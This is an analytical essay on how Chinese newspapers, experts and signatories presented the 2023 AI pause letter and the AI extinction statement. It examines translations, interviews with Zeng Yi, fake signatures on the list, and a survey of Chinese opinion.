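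Both of the articles that approve of the letter are in English. The Tsinghua compilers, who wrote for Chinese readers, were sceptical, and *Wenhui Bao*, the only party newspaper found to have discussed the letter at length in Chinese, was mostly reassuring. Editors might have thought it safer to support a pause when writing for foreigners, or useful as a sign that China was a responsible power. Four articles are too few to show this, and the pattern would not hold if a Chinese original appeared in *The Beijing News*. None of the four presents the pause as an American attempt to hold China back, although that would have been an easy argument for a state outlet.

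### The *Wenhui Bao* feature

The *Wenhui Bao* page of 12 May, by the reporter Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎), consists of a long feature and an interview with the signatory Zeng Yi. The letter was six weeks old, but it had become topical again when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google at the start of the month. Shen reported his warnings at some length. Hinton thought AI might be a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change. He added that people at least know they can cut carbon emissions, but have no idea where to start with AI. He also called the idea of stopping AI development too naive, so he agreed with the signatories only in part.

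In an editor's note on the page, the paper asked whether humanity might turn out to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. The feature also reported that OpenAI's long-term goal was an AI far more intelligent than people. Shen then asked where the real threat from large models lay, and began answering by paraphrasing the letter's four questions.

| The letter | *Wenhui Bao*, translated | What changed |
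|---|---|---|
| Should machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? | Should we allow machines to flood information channels and spread lies? | "Propaganda" is missing |
| Should we automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? | Should we automate all work, including work that gives people a sense of achievement? | Almost nothing |
| Should we develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? | Should we develop nonhuman intelligence that might eventually surpass or even replace us? | Four verbs became two |
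| Should we risk "loss of control of our civilization"? | Should we risk civilization going out of control? | "Our" is missing, so it is less clear who loses control |

Caution at a party newspaper may explain why "propaganda" is missing, since all five commercial translations had kept the word. However, Shen was paraphrasing, and "lies" covers much of what the signatories meant.

Shen's next interpretation departs much further from the letter. According to Shen, a careful reader will easily see that the industry's big names are anxious because they fear AI will dissolve the meaning of human existence and break apart the relationships of human society, not because it is about to become more intelligent than people.

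The letter does not support this reading. Its third question concerns minds that might outsmart and replace people, and Shen's paraphrase of it, two sentences earlier, contains the word "surpass". The signatories never mentioned meaning or human relationships. They came closest with the remark about fulfilling jobs and perhaps with the word "obsolete", and one could argue that a flood of untruth damages trust between people. But their main complaint was that developers could not control their own systems. Their proposed remedies, including protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and the tracking of highly capable systems, address that complaint and would do very little for anyone's sense of purpose.

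In the letter's footnotes, the Future of Life Institute cited twelve works to support the opening claim about profound risks. They include research on jobs and on the social harms of language models, but also Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, whose subtitle refers to "the Problem of Control".

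Shen's claim is defensible if it means only that the signatories were not announcing an imminent takeover by machines. They wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and that nonhuman minds "might eventually" outsmart people. But Shen presented the two fears as alternatives, and the signatories had asked about both.

The kind of danger affects what a reader would want done. Schools, labels and ordinary laws are plausible remedies for a gradual loss of purpose and trust, but much less plausible against a system that nobody can stop.

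### Brakes, rules and detectors

Most of the feature's reassurance comes from two experts. Liang Zheng, a deputy head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, saw the situation as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. Before a technology exists, regulators cannot foresee its effects, and once it exists, action is often too late or too expensive. Liang believed people had always escaped this dilemma by adapting their rules as they went along. His example was the car. Manufacturers fitted brakes before cars went on sale in large numbers, inspection and certification followed, and people were still adding airbags for protection more than a century after the car's invention. He admitted one difference, that AI was developing "too fast".

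The example supports the signatories at least as well as it supports Liang. They too wanted the equivalent of brakes in place before more powerful models arrived, and they proposed a pause to allow time to build it. Airbags are a better precedent for his view, since they show that people can improve a technology already in wide use. But improving a technology this way works only if early failures are survivable. A car crash kills a few people and engineers can study the wreck, whereas the signatories worried about a failure after which people would no longer be in control.

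Liang also thought large models were a long way from real intelligence. If intelligence were a sphere, he said, AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, would be the size of a needle's point, and large models would be only the outer layer. He said intelligence includes both *jisuan* (计算), calculation, and *suanji* (算计), the same two characters reversed, meaning scheming. Presumably he meant that machines can do only the first. Like the academics in *National Business Daily*, he was judging existing models, whereas the pause would have applied only to stronger ones.

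The second part of Liang's answer was that governments were already reacting in time. The feature lists a British policy paper of March, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the Chinese draft rules of 11 April, which he compared to a halter on generative AI. He highlighted the draft's requirements for reliable data, disclosure of AI-generated content and liability for harm. The signatories had also asked for disclosure and liability, but none of the three requirements would stop a company from training a model more powerful than GPT-4. Italy had acted over users' data and privacy, which is a separate issue from whether anyone can control the system.

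Liang recommended graded regulation, with strict limits in high-risk fields and only a label for ordinary office work or entertainment. This classifies AI by its use, whereas the signatories classified it by the power of the model. The two approaches can give opposite results for an office assistant that runs on the world's most capable model, since Liang's scheme would require only a label on what it writes.

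Zhang Weiqiang, the other expert, headed the AI governance institute at RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's AI research institute. He told *Wenhui Bao* that large models' decisions are inherently uncertain and that even their developers cannot accurately predict their output. He suggested that people treat AI as a new participant in social life, one whose thoughts nobody can see and who is easy to deceive. The signatories had used much the same facts to argue for a pause, but Zhang concluded that a model talking nonsense shows a technical defect rather than the beginnings of self-awareness, which made the problem sound like one for engineers to solve.

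The risks Zhang described mostly concern information. Fake content was becoming harder to recognise, and criminals were already using chatbots to write targeted phishing emails. A model that supplies a single answer might also enclose its users like the hero of *The Truman Show*, who does not know he lives on a television set. Zhang also feared that people would invent less, because those who can go straight to the right answer make fewer productive mistakes. The feature illustrates this with a story by the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin in which humanity dies out because it never errs. It therefore presents extinction as a consequence of human comfort, with no machine out of control.

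Zhang recommended detection, arguing that AI would not be so frightening as long as people could identify what it had produced and inform the public accurately. His own company, RealAI, offered a detection system that he described as internationally leading. Shen made this connection clear to readers and called such companies the "shield" against generative AI's "spear", but did not question whether Zhang's commercial interest might affect his judgement. Detection would help with the first of the letter's four questions but do little about the other three, since a company that labels its AI-generated text can still dismiss the people who used to write it, and a detector cannot stop an AI system.

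Zhang said that the month before, RealAI had made an image-recognition model from Meta fail by adding a small number of adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. He told the story to show how much safety work remained. But a detector that relies on similar methods might be just as easy to fool as the systems it is supposed to check.

The feature's last heading is advice to regulate technology with technology instead of worrying, and its final paragraph gives Liang's view. He expected people to look back on this period and recognise that AI is a tool, and he thought prompt and flexible governance could keep it one. In the same month, his own institute published a more worrying argument in English. *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2023) is a very short item about Russell, a member of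 the institute's academic committee. Russell recalled asking Microsoft whether its AI system now had internal goals of its own and being told, "We haven't the faintest idea." The institute published the item without comment, so it does not prove that the institute backed a pause.

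## How Chinese signatories of the pause letter were presented at home

Soon after the pause letter came out, a reader commenting on the Wenxuecity article asked whether any Chinese scientists had signed it. The article named only signatories who worked abroad. Several people in China had signed, but mainland outlets seem to have been slow to name them. *Global Times* mentioned Chinese signatories on 8 April without clearly identifying any, and *Wenhui Bao* named Zeng Yi on 12 May, six weeks after the letter's release. No earlier mainland report naming a Chinese signatory has turned up, but much of that spring's coverage has disappeared.

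### The signatories and their reasons

The South China Morning Post in Hong Kong published the fullest account from the first week. It spoke to several signatories, one of them on Sunday 2 April. Some names are missing from the surviving page, but a copy on the Indian trade site Communications Today, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, includes them all. The table lists the five people quoted in the article, plus Zeng, who was not quoted.

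| Signatory | Position in spring 2023 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Researcher, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Companies are building large models without preparing for the risks |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, Wuhan University | AI is advancing too fast |
| Zhang Yizhe | Associate professor, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Big companies do not coordinate their work, and many people may lose their jobs |
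| Zhao Yaxiong | Chief executive of the software start-up Tricorder Observability, formerly at Amazon | People have begun to let AI judge human work |
| Chen Yongli | Founder of Edgenesis, a start-up that works on connected devices | Nobody should take ChatGPT's power lightly |
| Alfonso Ngan | Associate dean of engineering, University of Hong Kong | Universities need time to adapt their teaching and assessment |

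Not all of these concerns lead to a pause. Cai thought ChatGPT had refuted the people who believed AI would never outsmart humans, which is close to the letter's third question. But he wanted to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI "in the metaverse" and coach it to be good, which would mean more work with AI, not less. Zhang did not agree with everything in the letter and hoped for a better system to coordinate language model development across companies. Ngan described something like a small-scale pause at his university, which was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy. Signing the letter therefore showed worry about the pace of development, but only sometimes support for the exact limit at GPT-4.

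The Indian site Firstpost relayed the Hong Kong report on 5 April. Das (2023) wrote in its article, *Halting AI*, that the Chinese signatories seemed to share an ulterior motive with Elon Musk, because China lacked the advanced chips to build anything better than GPT-4. This is somewhat plausible for Chinese industry as a whole, which was two years behind by Zhou Hongyi's estimate, but it explains these signatures poorly. Das offered no evidence about the people who had signed, and the *South China Morning Post* describes none of them as a developer of large models. Zhou and the executives at Boao spoke against a delay, though their companies built such models and could have gained from an American one.

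### False names on the early list

The published list of signatories was unreliable at first. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, people had impersonated Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many users discuss AI risk, copied the Xi entry into a thread called *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*. The entry began "Xi Jinping, Poeple's Republic of China, Chairman of the CCP", which misspells the country's name and gives the wrong party title, and then listed three foreign decorations. On 2 April, the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily repeated the story, citing *The Guardian*, in *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

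One commenter in the LessWrong thread believed the institute had checked the famous names at the top and was deleting other false entries as it noticed them. Another, who had helped to run an earlier petition, recalled that he or a colleague had read every name before it went up. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Pirate Wires for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that even the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates, both prominent on an early version of the letter, were fake. The institute then cleaned up the list and stopped displaying new names until it had verified them.

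A real signature from Xi would have been by far the strongest signal on AI risk from China's leadership up to that time. No mainland report of the false one has turned up. The Wenxuecity article questioned Altman's signature and did not mention Xi's, but it was written within hours of the letter's release, when Xi's name may not yet have appeared. The *Global Times* article of 8 April did not mention Xi's signature either, which is more informative because foreign newspapers had reported the fakes a week earlier. However, it also left out the false signatures of Altman and LeCun, so the omission may have had nothing to do with Xi. A mainland editor would still have had an obvious reason to avoid reporting a prank that put the party leader's name on a foreign petition.

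Because the list included fake signatures, a Chinese name on an early copy is by itself weak evidence that the person signed. An interview in which the person explains why they signed is much stronger evidence, and such interviews exist for Zeng and for some of the people in the Hong Kong report. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, also lists Zeng as a signatory.

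### Unidentified signatories in *Global Times*

The Chinese edition of *Global Times* discussed the letter at length a month before *Wenhui Bao* did, under the headline *一封联名公开信引爆科技圈!AI竞赛,踩刹车还是踩油门?* ("A joint open letter sets off an explosion in the technology world! In the AI race, step on the brake or the accelerator?") (Cao Siqi, 2023). Cao reported that well-known scholars and industry figures in China had also signed and expressed support. He quoted Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who called a pause a "slow science" strategy that would let technology unfold at a pace people could control. Cao also quoted Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who considered the warning necessary at that moment and suggested learning from the non-proliferation rules that followed the invention of nuclear weapons.

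Cao did not write that Duan and Liang had signed, and neither quotation mentions a signature, though a reader would assume they had. The article is therefore not enough evidence to add them to the table. It does not mention Zeng.

Liang is the expert who reassured *Wenhui Bao* readers five weeks later. His two positions are compatible, since a person can welcome a warning and still expect regulation to work. But the nuclear rules restrict who may have the weapons at all, and similar rules for AI might be much stricter than the graded regulation he recommended in May. The *Wenhui Bao* feature does not mention that he had supported the warning.

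Cao also quoted both Chinese supporters and Chinese opponents of a pause. The first supporters quoted at any length were Chinese, while the first opponents were two Americans, Bill Gates and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Further down, Zou Rongjin of Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology dismissed a halt, saying that people who already have cars will not go back to horse-drawn carriages. Xie Minxi, the founder of Concordia AI, took a middle position. He saw great social value in models at the level of GPT-4 and warned against excessive caution, but thought that prevention had to come first when a technology's risks were very severe.

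*Global Times* is a central outlet, so its article is stronger evidence than anything in *Wenhui Bao* of what the party centre tolerated in domestic coverage. Sympathetic views of the pause also appeared outside English editions, and Chinese experts could express them in a central outlet within ten days. Cao may have known the signatories' names and left them out, or may only have heard that there were some.

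### Zeng Yi's standing

*Wenhui Bao* identified Zeng as an expert in UNESCO's ad hoc group on the ethics of AI, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and director of the institute's centre for AI ethics and governance. A biography from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) lists another post, more closely connected to the government, as a board member of the national AI governance committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The committee's 2021 norms require AI to remain under human control.

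The biography is undated, but the post also appears in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* and in a later profile, Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, so he very probably held it in May 2023. The newspaper described him as a scientist with an international role in ethics, so its readers did not learn that a member of the ministry's own advisory committee had asked for a pause. The reporter, Shen Qiusha, may have shortened a long list of titles for lack of space, but the omission made the signature look less official and perhaps less remarkable.

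Zeng had worked on AI ethics before he signed the letter. He led the team that published the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles in May 2019, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. In 2020 he co-published an article on barriers to cooperation between cultures in AI ethics. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) mentions that article in its report on the extinction statement, which he also signed. His research is on AI modelled on the brain. He was also chief scientist for AI ethics and governance at the Tsinghua institute where Liang, the expert who calmed readers on the same newspaper page, was a deputy head.

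Signing did not visibly damage his career. The later profile still lists the national committee, along with a seat on a United Nations advisory body and his role as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He may have been criticised in private, but these posts make it unlikely that officials regarded the signature as disloyal.

### The interview of 12 May

*Wenhui Bao* headlined its article as a conversation with Zeng about why he signed in support of a pause. Shen's introduction says the letter had drawn unprecedented attention and presents Zeng as an expert in both the technology and its ethics. The paper did not treat his signing as something he had to excuse.

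Zeng's main reason was that generative AI could turn potential risks into actual ones within weeks. His word for "actual", *shicun* (实存), means here that a risk has become real, not that it threatens human survival ("existential" risk). He said that companies were all moving into large models but few of them talked about how to prevent harm, and that society, though unprepared, had begun to experiment "too early and too aggressively". He therefore thought a six-month pause was necessary to deal with some of the potential risks and think.

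Zeng said the six-month period was only a proposal, and that some result would be much better than no preparation. But he did not believe that people could think through the risks and guard against them in that time. His support for the pause is consistent with this doubt if the pause is a first step, and the letter itself asked for "at least" six months. He did not say what should happen when the six months ran out, and Shen did not press him on it. If the safety work was unfinished, his reasoning would seem to require a longer pause.

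Shen also did not ask whether Chinese companies should stop. Zeng complained that companies were all moving into large models, and he did not exempt Chinese ones. Several Chinese firms had announced models in the weeks before the interview, so a reader could have applied his words to them. But neither he nor Shen named a Chinese company or discussed who would enforce a pause, so the interview contains no direct criticism of domestic industry or the government.

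In answer to the second question, Zeng argued that existing AI is an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent and has no real understanding. The academics in *National Business Daily* had used similar claims to play down the danger, but for Zeng the lack of understanding was part of the danger. He argued that because such a tool is not alive and cannot bear responsibility, it may help people decide but must not decide for them. Yet many fields, he said, were trying to put it in people's place and wrongly giving it the duties of a responsible agent. He may have had in mind cases such as a hospital letting a program choose a treatment, which would be a problem even if the program never developed desires of its own.

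This argument counters the view that only a self-aware machine could be dangerous, but it does not support everything in the letter. People who hand over too many decisions can in principle take them back, but the signatories also feared systems so capable that nobody could correct them. Zeng's account of AI as a mere tool does not explain how that could happen. He might have replied that a system can be powerful without understanding anything. He combines these ideas in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, undated slides from a later talk, describing machine intelligence that seems intelligent, is not, and "may be Very Risky".

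Shen's third question came closest to the subject of loss of control. She asked whether people could always keep AI under control as a tool, and how. Zeng replied that "we have no choice" and must do everything possible on ethical and safety frameworks, testing and responsible deployment. He then said that AI was mostly used in education and health, where the economic returns are clearer, and contributed almost nothing on biodiversity, climate change or fairness. He recommended principles, legislation and technical tools that put legal requirements into practice. He never said whether he expected people to stay in control. "We have no choice" may mean that the outcome is too important to give up on, not that he was confident it would be good.

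In answer to the last two questions, which were not about the pause, Zeng said he wanted people to do more creative and caring work, such as looking after children and the elderly. He also wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs AI, and said people should be able to choose whether to use it. The national committee's 2021 norms include the same right to refuse an AI service, although the interview does not mention the norms. He recommended that parents anxious to introduce their children to AI early turn to psychology and philosophy instead.

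### What the paper made of his position

Shen's interview covers Zeng's case for a pause at some length, and the same page includes two of his more alarming judgements. He considered AI at least as important a threat as climate change, and possibly a more urgent one. He also called the governance of AI a compulsory exam question rather than an optional one. The editor's note at the top of the page uses the same expression for the future direction of humanity. The editor may have borrowed it from him, though it is a common figure of speech.

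The feature next to the interview, by contrast, cites Zeng only as an authority on what large models lack. He explains that a chatbot that offers to cheer up an unhappy user has merely connected pieces of text, and that without a concept of "I" it cannot put itself in another person's position or feel empathy. The feature does not identify him as a signatory. It repeats his warning that potential risks may become real within weeks almost word for word, but presents it as the reporter's own explanation of a remark by Liang. A reader who skipped the interview would have taken Zeng for another expert who doubted the models' abilities.

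The reporter probably divided one conversation with Zeng between two articles and put each quotation where it fitted. A deliberate attempt to soften his views seems less likely, since his support for a pause was in the adjacent headline. But the split suited the feature's reassuring message, because the calmer half of Zeng's argument appeared without the conclusion he had drawn from it.

Three searches in Chinese found no other interview with Zeng from that spring, but they are too few to show that no other outlet spoke to him. The nearest comparison is *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), a statement in English on his centre's website, dated 5 June, six days after the release of the extinction statement. It refers directly to "existential risks to humans", calls for thorough research and "extreme and stress testing" to reduce them as far as possible,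 and proposes a Global AI Safety Committee in which every country would take part.

The newspaper interview uses none of that vocabulary. Zeng or the editors may have avoided talk of extinction in front of domestic readers. It is equally possible that the extinction statement had made existential risk a current topic, so that in June he addressed a question nobody had asked him in May. Both texts support testing and governance, but in June Zeng named a worse outcome and relied on a permanent international body instead of a six-month pause.

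### The survey of 566 people

Zeng had also tried to find out what others in China thought. His two centres, CLAI and CAIEG, found opinion on the pause almost evenly split in the questionnaire. Their write-up gives the results as percentages, which don't show how few people separated the two sides.

These percentages correspond to 155 supporters of the letter's pause, 32 supporters of the wider one, 173 opponents and 167 people who expected no effect. The write-up does not account for the remaining 39. The team combined the two groups of supporters, which put them ahead of the opponents by 33.04 to 30.57 per cent, a lead of 14 people. That lead depends on leaving out those who expected no effect, although the team listed their reasons together with the opponents'. If they are grouped with the opponents, 60 per cent of respondents did not back a pause. Some of those who expected no effect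 may have liked the idea but doubted that anyone would comply, so it would be wrong to call them all opponents.

The 90.81 per cent support for a compulsory safety framework is the most striking result but one of the least informative, because the question included no particular rule, cost or delay. A respondent could have been thinking of anything from a label on generated text to a licence for each model. Still, 82.66 per cent of those who opposed a pause also wanted a compulsory framework, so opposing a pause did not generally mean opposing regulation.

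The sample has weaknesses beyond self-selection and a signatory's part in the survey. The team did not explain how it found its respondents. About 92 per cent already knew of large models and 85 per cent had used products based on them, so they were not representative of the country. Anonymity may have helped respondents answer frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who they were.

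Some of the groups were also very small. The large-model practitioners could have numbered as few as 70, the smallest group that fits the reported shares of 45.71 per cent against the pause (32 people) and 81.43 per cent for a compulsory framework (57 people). In a group of that size, the "more than 24 per cent" who supported the letter's pause would be about 17 people, which is enough to show that such supporters existed but not to estimate how common they were in Chinese laboratories. The 15.38 per cent of health and biology respondents who expected a negative effect on themselves could be as few as two people out of 13.

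The write-up describes the 45.71 per cent in two ways, but it must be the share of practitioners who were opposed, because no whole number of people out of 173 opponents gives that percentage. The team attached the impossible 0.15 per cent to a fear of large models as tools of competition between nations. That figure could be a share of written comments, if some people made several, or a mistake.

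Supporters of a pause wrote about opaque models, misuse and unemployment, but also about threats to human existence, conscious machines and the future enslavement of humanity. Regardless of how representative the sample was, these comments show that people in China were expressing the letter's gravest fears in the week of its release, and more bluntly than Zeng did in *Wenhui Bao*. Domestic readers may never have seen the survey's results. A search in Chinese found no mainland outlet that had carried them, though a single search is not conclusive, and the survey does not come up in Shen's interview with its first author.

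A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a similar question. Of these, 35.16 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43.29 per cent opposed it. The survey paid respondents a small sum and included no answer option for people who thought a pause would fail, so the higher share of opponents does not necessarily mean that opposition had grown. Support was close to a third in both surveys, but neither sample represents the Chinese public.

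## How the extinction statement was reported in May and June 2023

Readers in China could learn of the extinction statement on the evening of its release from ChainCatcher, the cryptocurrency site that had covered the pause letter within hours. Its news flash, *OpenAI CEO and 350 other AI industry professionals sign an open letter* (2023), is timestamped 22:31 on 30 May, which was mid-morning in New York if the site used Beijing time. The surviving reports from the next three weeks are fewer and shorter than those on the pause letter, and several retell foreign news.

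### The surviving reports

ChainCatcher credited *The New York Times*. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) described industry leaders who feared that the technology they were building "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity". ChainCatcher's headline keeps some of that doubt by using "could". The text of the news flash survives in an English copy on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That copy has "will" instead of "might", though a translator may have introduced the change. It also omits Roose's point that the signatories were building the technology, which readers could have worked out from the names of three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

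TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, reported the statement on 31 May in a single paragraph that cites the Center for AI Safety directly. The report names three Chinese signatories, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but includes no comment from them. It mentions the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind only by their positions.

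The longest report found in Chinese is a translation of an article by Tristan Bove (2023). Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American business magazine, published it on 3 June with the English original underneath. Bove reported two objections to the statement. Some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss future extinction while misinformation and bias were already causing harm. Others accused company heads such as Altman of raising the subject to distract people from those problems, including fake news in an election year.

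The complaint about distraction depends on whether a warning about extinction takes time and money away from work on bias. The signatories had asked for extinction risk to be a priority "alongside" other dangers, but a regulator with a small staff still has to decide what to do first. A self-interested warning can still be correct, and the accusation of bad motives fits Altman better than Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak more openly about the risks, as Bove also reported.

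Fortune China's readers encountered the argument from present harms in Bove's American article. Most Chinese critics of the pause letter had made other arguments, such as that GPT-4 lacked self-awareness or that China was far from the frontier. The argument from present harms suited Chinese regulators, whose April draft rules dealt with data, labels and liability, but Bove did not mention those rules or include any Chinese experts.

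Two central state outlets referred to the extinction statement in English. Global Times (2023) quoted it on 10 June in a report on a Beijing conference. A week later CGTN posted Mitchell's (2023) video *Will AI tech bring human extinction?*, apparently on its US site. The written introduction describes experts as "frantically sounding the alarm" and the video as examining "whether the hype is warranted". CGTN's reports on the pause letter had been more neutral.

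One Chinese-language search each for Xinhua, the Shanghai news site *The Paper*, *Reference News* and *Science and Technology Daily* found no reports of the statement. *Reference News*, Xinhua's digest of the foreign press, would have been a likely place for a translated story. No search covered *People's Daily*, China Central Television or the business magazine *Caixin* by name, so whether they reported the statement is unknown. In Hong Kong, RTHK's *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023) appeared at 10:59 on 31 May, so a newsroom in the same time zone as mainland China could cover the statement as ordinary morning news.

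| Report | Date | Language | Number of signatories | Signatories named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCatcher | 30 May | Apparently Chinese, with an English version | 350 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio |
| TechNode | 31 May | English | More than 370 | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan, Zeng Yi |
| Bove, Fortune China | 3 June | Chinese and English | More than 300 | Altman, Hinton, Bengio |
| Global Times | 10 June | English | "Hundreds" | Altman |

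### "Extinction" and "global priority" in Chinese

Fortune China's translator used stronger words than Bove had. Bove mostly wrote of "existential risks", a term that can include disasters in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The translator rendered it as 灭绝风险 (*miejue fengxian*), "extinction risk", which excludes such disasters. The translator also changed the technology's "potentially world-ending capabilities" to 灭世风险 (*mieshi fengxian*), roughly "the risk of destroying the world". A caption under Altman's photograph repeats that AI may bring a risk of extinction. A Chinese editor who wanted to play down the warning probably wouldn't have kept these words.

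The surviving Chinese text has several gaps, which probably arose when someone copied the page. It lacks the extinction sentence, although the colon introducing it remains, and no editor would deliberately cut the sentence the article is about. It also lacks a remark about Altman's testimony to the American Congress and Hinton's explanation that he did not sign the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". The omission of Hinton's comment looks suspicious on its own, but anyone who read the English version below could still see it.

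One Chinese blogger translated the start of the statement as 降低人工智能灭绝的风险, which literally means "reduce the risk of artificial intelligence extinction". A reader could take this to mean that AI itself might go extinct, though the rest of the post makes the intended meaning clear. The blogger's phrase for "global priority", 全球的优先事项, is accurate. Like Binance's copy of the ChainCatcher flash, the post uses a verb meaning "become" where the English statement has "be". This implies slightly more strongly that the world was not yet treating the risk as a priority.

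A more important change came from the American press. Roose paraphrased the sentence as a call to treat AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war, and the blogger used much the same expression. This wording blurs the distinction between priority and size, because a danger can deserve equal priority without being equally large, for instance when far fewer people are working on it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own press release had already blurred this distinction, so the change did not originate in Chinese coverage.

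RTHK added something different, reporting that "global leaders" should be working to reduce the risk, although the statement did not specify who should act. That omission was convenient for mainland newspapers, which could print the statement without implying that Beijing had failed to do something. The statement also contains nothing like the pause letter's references to propaganda, democracy or unelected technology leaders, so translators had no obvious political reason to change it.

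### Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan and the missing interviews

Chinese names appear near the top of the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), is ninth, just above Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Zeng is fifteenth and Zhan, an assistant professor, is sixteenth. The list now also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. The number of Chinese signatories therefore depends on the date of the list and on who counts as Chinese, but the three names TechNode gave match an early copy.

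No Chinese-language report has been found that named any of the three. The most likely reason is that the writers worked from foreign news. The Center for AI Safety opened its press release with Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis, and ChainCatcher named the same four and Amodei in its news flash. A journalist who didn't look at the full list would not have known that it included anyone from Tsinghua. TechNode, which cited the centre as its source, found all three within a day.

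One name on the list could have made a mainland editor cautious. An early copy includes Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, with a ministerial title that mainland media would normally print only in quotation marks or with changes. This could explain why an outlet did not reproduce the whole list, but not why a short article left out Zhang, since a reporter could easily have named him without naming anyone from Taiwan.

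Zhang was also an obvious person to interview. He was the most senior of the three by title, and his institute describes him as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the highest honours for a scientist in China. Three searches found no interview in which he explained why he signed, and no announcement by Tsinghua that he had. Nothing has turned up on Zhan's reasons either. His signature shows that he accepted the statement, but not whether he feared machines that escape control, criminals who misuse them or something else.

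The institute did publicise Zhang's signing of a similar statement a few months later. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language account of an October 2023 meeting in England lists him among the scientists who signed a joint statement about uncontrolled AI development and "intolerable" risks to all humanity. Zhang had helped to convene that meeting, so the institute had more to report than his signature. The October account makes it less likely that Tsinghua objected to such warnings in principle, but it may still have been cautious in May, when Chinese institutions had fewer examples to follow.

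The contrast with coverage of the pause letter is clearest for Zeng, who signed both texts. 沈 interviewed him about the letter for *Wenhui Bao* on 12 May. No comparable interview about the extinction statement has turned up, although it appeared less than three weeks later and two colleagues from Tsinghua also signed it. *Wenhui Bao* may have felt it had already covered his views.

Foreign analysts later gave the Chinese signatures more importance than the domestic press apparently had. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the inclusion of senior Chinese figures in the statement, and in the British AI safety summit of November 2023, as part of a years-long growth of Chinese interest in AI safety. This may fairly reflect the signatures' value to the signatories, since a scientist can gain contacts abroad without press coverage at home, but it is not evidence that the Chinese public had heard of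 the signatures.

Despite the lack of coverage, Chinese scientists did discuss these dangers with domestic audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based largely on Chinese-language sources, describes many warnings from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that were not promoted in English, and on this basis rejects the theory that such warnings are a show for outsiders. Compared with these speeches, the extinction statement was unusual because Chinese scientists supported an English text from an American organisation and seem to have said little about it in Chinese.

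### The Beijing conference of June 2023

On 10 June, eleven days after the statement's release, Altman spoke by video at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online, and that the impressive guest list had earned the event the nickname "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show for the Chinese New Year. China Policy dates the conference to 9–11 June, but Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) says it closed on 10 June, and *Global Times* also describes a two-day event.

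The speakers held very different views of the two texts. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, had signed both. Altman and Hinton, who feared extinction but had not asked for a pause, had signed only the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, had refused to sign the pause letter.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and Yu Yingjie, a vice-mayor of Beijing, spoke at the opening, according to China Policy, which also notes the organisers' particular focus on AI risks and ethics. Their attendance makes it unlikely that officials considered extreme AI risk unfit for a public event in the capital, though it does not show that they agreed with Russell or Hinton. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists the conference among the Chinese events of 2023 that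 discussed such risks in depth.

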